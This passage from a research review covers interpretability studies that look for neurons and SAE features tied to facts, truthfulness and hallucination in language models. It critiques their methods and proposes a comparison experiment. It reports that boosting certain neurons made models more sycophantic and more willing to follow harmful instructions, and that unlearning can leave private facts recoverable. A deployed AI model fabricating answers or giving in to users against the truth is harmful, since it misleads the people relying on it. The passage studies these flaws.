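*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It looked for neurons that respond consistently to prompts about one entity, such as a person or a city. Suppressing these neurons made the model lose facts about that entity in particular. Activating just one of them often steered the model towards facts about the entity, even when the text contained a placeholder instead of the name. Some of the neurons also responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and names in other languages, so they do more than recognise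 a string of letters.

These results needn't conflict with Shone and Dunlap's. To answer any question about Paris, the model has to identify Paris as the subject, and that step could depend on a few neurons. The model could then use many neurons and several paths to get from Paris to France. In that case, single neurons would be a good way to find who or what a question is about, but a poor way to find a particular fact about it. Suppressing the neuron for Paris to remove one fact would also damage other facts about Paris.

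### Important but not necessary

In the "Dublin" example, each of the four neurons has an attribution score of 2, which is correct because each adds exactly that much to the lead. But the model still answers "Dublin" when any one or two of them are removed. A neuron can therefore rank at the top, have a readable meaning and contribute to the answer without being necessary for it.

A failed ablation is therefore weak evidence against attribution. If removing the top neuron doesn't change the answer, researchers should check how far the logits moved and try removing the top neurons together before deciding that the score was wrong. Attribution scores can still be wrong, and Zhang and Wang found that gradient estimates were much less accurate on factual recall than on the name task. Researchers need a better attribution method when the score is wrong, but not when the neuron is merely redundant.

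Redundancy is a bigger problem for people who want to delete a fact. A list of the highest-scoring neurons for one prompt can explain how the model answered that prompt and still miss the neurons that would supply the answer after an edit. Researchers would have to run attribution again on the edited model, with other wordings and tasks, until no path to the fact is left. An SAE has the same problem, because several features can carry the same fact.

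A model may still contain a fact after it has stopped giving the answer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned new facts one after another and later failed to answer questions about the earlier ones. The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to a sentence stating each fact. For forgotten facts learned from repeated statements, about 69 per cent of the original increase in log-probability remained. When asked about an earlier fact, the model often gave the newest one instead.

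Deliberate unlearning can leave facts in the model too. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, unlearning that held up across different questions seemed to work through something like a backdoor. The private facts that Chen and colleagues erased may also still be in the model. They counted how often the model failed to answer. A stricter test would also measure whether the model still assigns a higher probability to the real social security number than to a random one.

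## Does attribution find the units that decide whether an answer is true or made up?

When a language model hasn't learned a fact, it often makes up a plausible answer, called a hallucination. Finding the units responsible could help developers warn users or get the model to answer "I don't know". But attribution finds the units that contributed to whichever output researchers choose, true or false. If a model answers that the capital of Ireland is Cork, attribution can find the neurons that produced "Cork". Some of them, such as neurons for Ireland or for naming a city, would have contributed just as much to "Dublin".

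Studies in this area look for three different kinds of unit:

- units that produce the answer, whether it is right or wrong
- units that signal whether the model knows the answer, and so affect whether it answers or declines
- units that predict an error, because their activity differs between right and wrong answers

Attribution is designed to find units that produce an output. It can also find units that make the model answer or decline, if researchers set m to how much more likely the model is to answer than to decline. A unit can predict errors well without affecting the answer, because prediction requires only a correlation.

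### Neurons for the true option

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, applied attribution to truthfulness most directly. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Each question came with one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. Using integrated gradients (IG), they scored each neuron's contribution to the probability of each letter and took the difference:

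D = IG(letter of the true answer) − IG(letter of the false answer)

If a neuron adds 0.03 to the probability of the true answer's letter and subtracts 0.02 from the probability of the other letter, D is 0.05. A neuron that always makes the letter A more likely has a positive D when A is the true answer and a negative D when it isn't, so its average D is close to zero. Li and colleagues kept neurons that stood out on at least 40 per cent of the questions and had an average D significantly above zero. They searched the attention layers as well as the MLPs, so some of their "neurons" aren't MLP neurons.

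They then set these neurons to zero. The table shows each model's accuracy, in per cent, before and after. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, also had two options per question here, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has four.

| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35 | 65.7 → 58.6 | 63.5 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 114 | 55.6 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 55.2 | 51.9 → 44.5 |
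| OLMo 2 7B | 655 | 50.8 → 49.4 | 60.1 → 59.5 | 50.8 → 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 62.2 → 43.3 | 70.2 → 62.4 | 61.3 → 53.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 181 | 58.1 → 50.0 | 63.4 → 52.1 | 45.2 → 44.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 75 | 61.9 → 49.4 | 59.1 → 49.9 | 58.7 → 55.7 |

Setting the same number of random neurons to zero changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by less than one point. The selected neurons matter for these tests, and the effect mostly carries over to questions that weren't used to select them.

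It's less clear that these neurons represent truth. Li and colleagues used only questions that the model answered correctly, so the true option was always the one the model picked. A neuron that turns the model's choice into a letter, whether the choice is right or wrong, would therefore score just as well as a neuron for truth. Without such neurons, the model would have to guess, and four of the six models ended up within a point of the 50 per cent expected from guessing on TruthfulQA. OLMo 2 7B's accuracy fell almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on MMLU but barely changed on TriviaQA. That looks more like trouble answering multiple-choice questions than a loss of truthfulness.

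The result for Llama 3.1 8B is the best evidence for truth neurons, because the model's accuracy fell well below 50 per cent, which means it chose false answers more often than true ones. A good test would be to score the same neurons on questions the model gets wrong. A neuron that tracks truth should still favour the true option, while one that only tracks the model's choice should favour the false option.

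### Neurons that predict hallucinations

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity predicts that an answer is wrong. They asked six models questions from TriviaQA, ten times each and without options to choose from. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model was writing the answer, using a score called CETT:

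CETT = length of (a_i × down_i) / length of the layer's MLP output

A neuron with an activation of 5.3 and an output vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 2.65. If the whole MLP output has a length of 40, the neuron's CETT is 2.65/40, or about 0.07.

Gao and colleagues describe CETT as a measure of causal efficacy, but it is closer to a measure of how active a neuron is. The model's answer doesn't appear in the formula, so CETT isn't attribution in the sense of IG or RelP, and a neuron can score highly by adding a large vector that later layers don't use. CETT also drops the sign, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" gets the same score as one that suppresses it equally strongly. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, used a similar method on medical questions and found that CETT detected errors hardly any better than the plain output of the neuron's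 gate.

To find the most predictive neurons, Gao and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the CETT scores of all neurons at once, with an L1 penalty:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σ |w_i|

where w_i is the weight of neuron i. The penalty drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons that keep a positive weight are the "H-neurons". They made up at most 0.035 per cent of a model's neurons, and only about nine neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

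The table shows how often the classifier told right answers from wrong ones. The results in brackets are for the same number of random neurons. Guessing would give 50 per cent. NQ-Open contains questions from web searches, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
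|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

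H-neurons did better than random neurons in every case except Llama 3.1 8B on invented things, where they did worse than guessing. The results on invented things are hard to interpret because a classifier could score well just by recognising refusals. The truthful response to a question about a medicine that doesn't exist is presumably to decline, and a refusal is worded very differently from an answer. This might be why even random neurons reached 80.9 per cent in Mistral 7B.

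Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, repeat misleading claims from the prompt, abandon a right answer when the user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. The trend wasn't perfectly steady; in Gemma 3 4B, for example, agreement with doubtful users rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this tendency over-compliance and suggest that making up an answer is one form of it. But these four tests don't measure whether suppressing the neurons makes a model invent fewer facts.

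### Why L1 picks one neuron from a group

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, and could again detect wrong answers with very few neurons. In Gemma, four to nine neurons per dataset gave an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open.

They then ran five checks on whether these neurons are special. In one, 19 of the 22 H-neurons from the three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier hadn't selected.

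The L1 penalty explains how this happens. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the best prediction needs a total weight of 2. An L2 penalty, the main alternative, adds up the squares of the weights instead of their sizes:

| Weight of A | Weight of B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2λ | 4λ |
| 1 | 1 | 2λ | 2λ |
| 0 | 2 | 2λ | 4λ |

The L2 penalty is smallest for an even split, while the L1 penalty is the same for all three. If B's activations are 5 per cent larger than A's, B alone needs a weight of only about 1.9, so L1 gives A a weight of zero, although both neurons carry the same information. A slightly different set of questions could reverse the choice.

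The other checks fit this explanation. When Cavus and colleagues retrained the classifier with an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the H-neurons were among its top-ranked neurons. They also resampled the training questions and measured the overlap between the selected sets, dividing the number of neurons two sets shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69. Two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six.

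However, a correlation of 0.7 doesn't make the 19 neurons interchangeable with their partners, because it means that one neuron accounts for only about half of the variance in the other. Gemma 3 4B also has 348,160 neurons, so many randomly chosen neurons may have an equally close partner. The selection isn't arbitrary either, because the sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. One of these four, in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's set for BioASQ. But no neuron appeared in Gemma's sets for all three datasets.

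### Random neurons catch up

Vankadaru and colleagues found that in four models, a large enough random sample of neurons detected errors about as well as a carefully selected set, as we would expect if many neurons carry the same signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, 500 random neurons from the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.863 for the study's best classifier and 0.815 for all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Selecting neurons helped mainly for sets of fewer than about 50 and made no difference by about 300.

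Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, found the same pattern at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes its answer. With several thousand neurons, random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked ones in all three models tested, perhaps because the top-ranked neurons carry mostly the same information. With a few dozen neurons or fewer, selection usually helped. On TriviaQA, 16 selected neurons were enough to beat a linear classifier trained on the final layer's entire residual stream. The signal is widespread, but the lowest-ranked neurons did little better than guessing.

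This helps explain why H-neurons clearly beat random neurons in Gao and colleagues' tests, which compared very small sets, where selection helps most. The result shows that a few neurons can predict many errors, but not that only those neurons carry the signal.

An error may be predictable before the answer begins just because the question is hard, so predicting it doesn't by itself show that the model represents whether it has learned the answer. A neuron that responds to rare names would predict errors quite well, because models learn less about obscure people, even if it carried no information about whether the model had learned the particular fact. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare facts the model has and hasn't learned about equally obscure subjects.

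### From trivia to law and computer code

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-neuron classifiers on six subjects in five models and tested each classifier on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons, so a detector needs separate training for each.

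But several of the six tasks have little to do with made-up facts. They include classifying financial news as positive or negative, making moral judgements, and checking code for security flaws. A model that misjudges the tone of a news item hasn't invented anything, so there's no strong reason to expect the same neurons to be involved.

Detectors do better when both tasks involve recalling facts. In Cavus and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3 4B, a classifier trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. Training on BioASQ and testing on TriviaQA gave a lower AUROC of 0.626. Results can also vary widely within one subject. Vankadaru and colleagues trained a detector for Llama 3.1 8B on medical entrance exam questions. Its AUROC was 0.762 on questions from another medical exam. On questions about research papers, it was 0.630 for an expert-labelled set and 0.856 for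 a larger, automatically generated set, though the model gave only 89 wrong answers in the larger set.

Some of Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers did worse than guessing on new subjects. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons can signal an error in one subject and a correct answer in another. A simpler explanation may be that the classifiers detect which answer the model gave. If a model says "yes" too often on one task, most of its errors are "yes" answers, so a classifier can do well by detecting "yes". On a task where the model says "no" too often, the same classifier would be wrong most of the time.

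### Suppressing the neurons

Setting nine H-neurons to zero in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while setting random neurons in the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2 per cent, a difference of only one point. Cavus and colleagues describe the full drop of 2.4 points as a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test compares the model without its H-neurons with the normal model, not with the model whose random neurons were set to zero.

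The drop in accuracy is also surprising, because suppressing neurons that cause a model to make things up should not make it less accurate. The model may have declined to answer more often, which would lower its accuracy because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. In that case, it may have made up fewer facts even though its accuracy fell. Their measure can't distinguish this from the model simply becoming worse at answering.

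Two other attempts found no reliable effect. Vaddi and Vaddi set H-neurons to zero in three models, and the share of wrong answers changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Vankadaru and colleagues tried to steer four medical and general models on four datasets, and none of the 16 combinations showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some of these tests were weak because they included fewer than 50 wrong answers.

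These results are compatible with the finding that H-neurons affect over-compliance, which is a different behaviour. The models may also still use the signal, because other neurons may make up for the removed ones, as in the earlier "Dublin" example. And if hundreds of neurons carry information about whether an answer is likely to be wrong, removing nine would probably have little effect.

### Features for knowing and not knowing

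The evidence that particular units affect whether a model makes something up is stronger for SAE features. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Gemma 2 that respond to whether the model recognises a person, place or other entity. Steering with these features could make the model decline to answer questions about entities it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't. The SAEs were trained on the base model, but the features also affected the chat version, which suggests that chat training used a signal the base model already had.

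Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced the Dallas question with a cross-layer transcoder, also traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, this suppression can lead it to make up an answer.

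Attribution is well suited to this case because the choice between answering and declining is an output that researchers can trace. But these features affect whether the model attempts an answer, not whether the answer is true, so a model can recognise a city and still recall the wrong country.

#### Uncertain or wrong

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, separated being uncertain from being wrong. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities of the four options:

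H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.39, while giving one option 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each gives about 0.17. They looked for SAE features that were more active when the model was uncertain but right, or confident but wrong, than when it was confident and right. They then suppressed some of the features in each group. These are the results for Llama:

| Features more active when the model is | Number found | Effect of suppressing features on accuracy |
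|---|---|---|
| uncertain | 700 | fell by up to 10.2 points for a single feature |
| wrong | 255 | fell by 0.03 points per feature on average |
| either uncertain or wrong | 102 | rose by 1.1 points for 55 features together |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the model has features that reliably track its errors but don't affect its answers. But they tested a very large number of features without correcting for chance findings, so many of these 255 features could be false positives. False positives would also explain why suppressing the features had no effect, and why only 7.5 per cent stayed in the same group when the researchers changed the cut-off for uncertainty.

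They also describe the third group as harmful, because suppressing 55 of these features raised accuracy slightly and cut the average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. The lower entropy isn't clearly an improvement. A model has an entropy of roughly 0.205 when it gives its top option a probability of 96 per cent and splits the rest evenly, yet this model was right only 63 per cent of the time. Suppressing the features made the model much more confident but only slightly more accurate, so users would have less warning of its mistakes.

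Just three features from the third group, all in one layer, predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787. When the model answered only the 53 per cent of questions it was predicted to be most likely to get right, its accuracy rose from 62 to 81 per cent. However, the entropy of the model's output did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.805, so developers who can read the output probabilities may not need the features.

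#### Attribution from features to wrong answers

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, come closest to using attribution to find units for false answers. They worked with Gemma 2 9B and SAEs of 131,072 features. First they found the layers, 23 to 35 out of 42, where the features active during wrong answers moved furthest away from those active during right ones. In these layers, they scored each feature by how much it directly favoured the wrong answer over the right one:

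score = activation × (decoder direction · [output direction of wrong token − output direction of right token])

If a feature's activation is 4 and the dot product is 0.4, the feature adds 1.6 logits to the wrong answer's lead. Like the logit lens, this score leaves out the feature's effects through later layers. Researchers need the right answer to compute the score, but only while choosing features. They kept the top 100 features and trained a classifier on those features' activations.

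The classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 on HaluEval, its training dataset, and 0.80 on TriviaQA. With random features from the same layers, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.76 on HaluEval and 0.64 to 0.68 on TriviaQA. Attribution was therefore a good way to choose features for detecting errors. Some of these features also have recognisable meanings. One appeared when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993, and another when it confused pairs of scientists such as Tesla and Edison.

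Features like these probably produce particular wrong answers rather than give a general signal that the model is making something up. A feature for 1993 should also help the model answer correctly when the right answer is 1993. Chen, Fan and colleagues call their detection method causal, but their main evidence is that a classifier trained on the features works well. Ablating the features and counting how many wrong answers disappear would test the causal claim more directly.

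Information about whether an answer is correct isn't always concentrated in a few SAE features. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) examined 24,576 features in GPT-2 Small and found that no single one explained more than 6 per cent of the variance in correctness, while linear classifiers trained on the model's activations explained over 35 per cent. The comparison favours the classifiers because they use a whole activation vector, but the result resembles findings for neurons, where the signal is also spread over many units.

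### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare neurons and SAE features, both chosen by attribution, on the same test of factual truthfulness. The neuron studies above have no SAE baseline, and the SAE studies have no MLP neuron baseline. Vaddi and Vaddi mention both IG and SAEs as things still to test.

Gemma 3 4B would be a good model for this comparison. Google has published SAEs and transcoders for its chat version, and both Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues have already looked for H-neurons in it. Researchers could run the experiment in four steps:

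1. Ask open questions ten times each, and keep facts that the model always gets right, facts that it always gets wrong, and questions about invented things. Match the known and unknown facts by type and by how well known their subjects are.
2. Choose two outputs to explain. One is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The other is the logit of the first token of a refusal minus that of the answer.
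3. Score neurons and features with the same method, such as RelP, and ablate equal numbers of each on new questions. For features, subtract only their own contributions, so that the SAE's reconstruction error doesn't affect the result.
4. Count right answers, made-up answers and refusals separately, and check that the model's other abilities are intact.

The last step is important because accuracy alone can be misleading. Suppose the model answers 100 questions, and ablation has one of these effects:

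| Units ablated | Right | Made up | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Units that make the model guess | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Units that make the model answer at all | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Units that recall facts | 20 | 70 | 10 |

Ablating the units that make the model guess removes 30 made-up answers but leaves accuracy at 50 per cent, so a study that measured only accuracy would find no effect. The models in the last two rows have the same accuracy, although one has become too cautious and the other makes up most of its answers.

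Researchers could also ablate H-neurons and random neurons in the same experiment. This would show whether the neurons that best predict made-up answers also help cause them.
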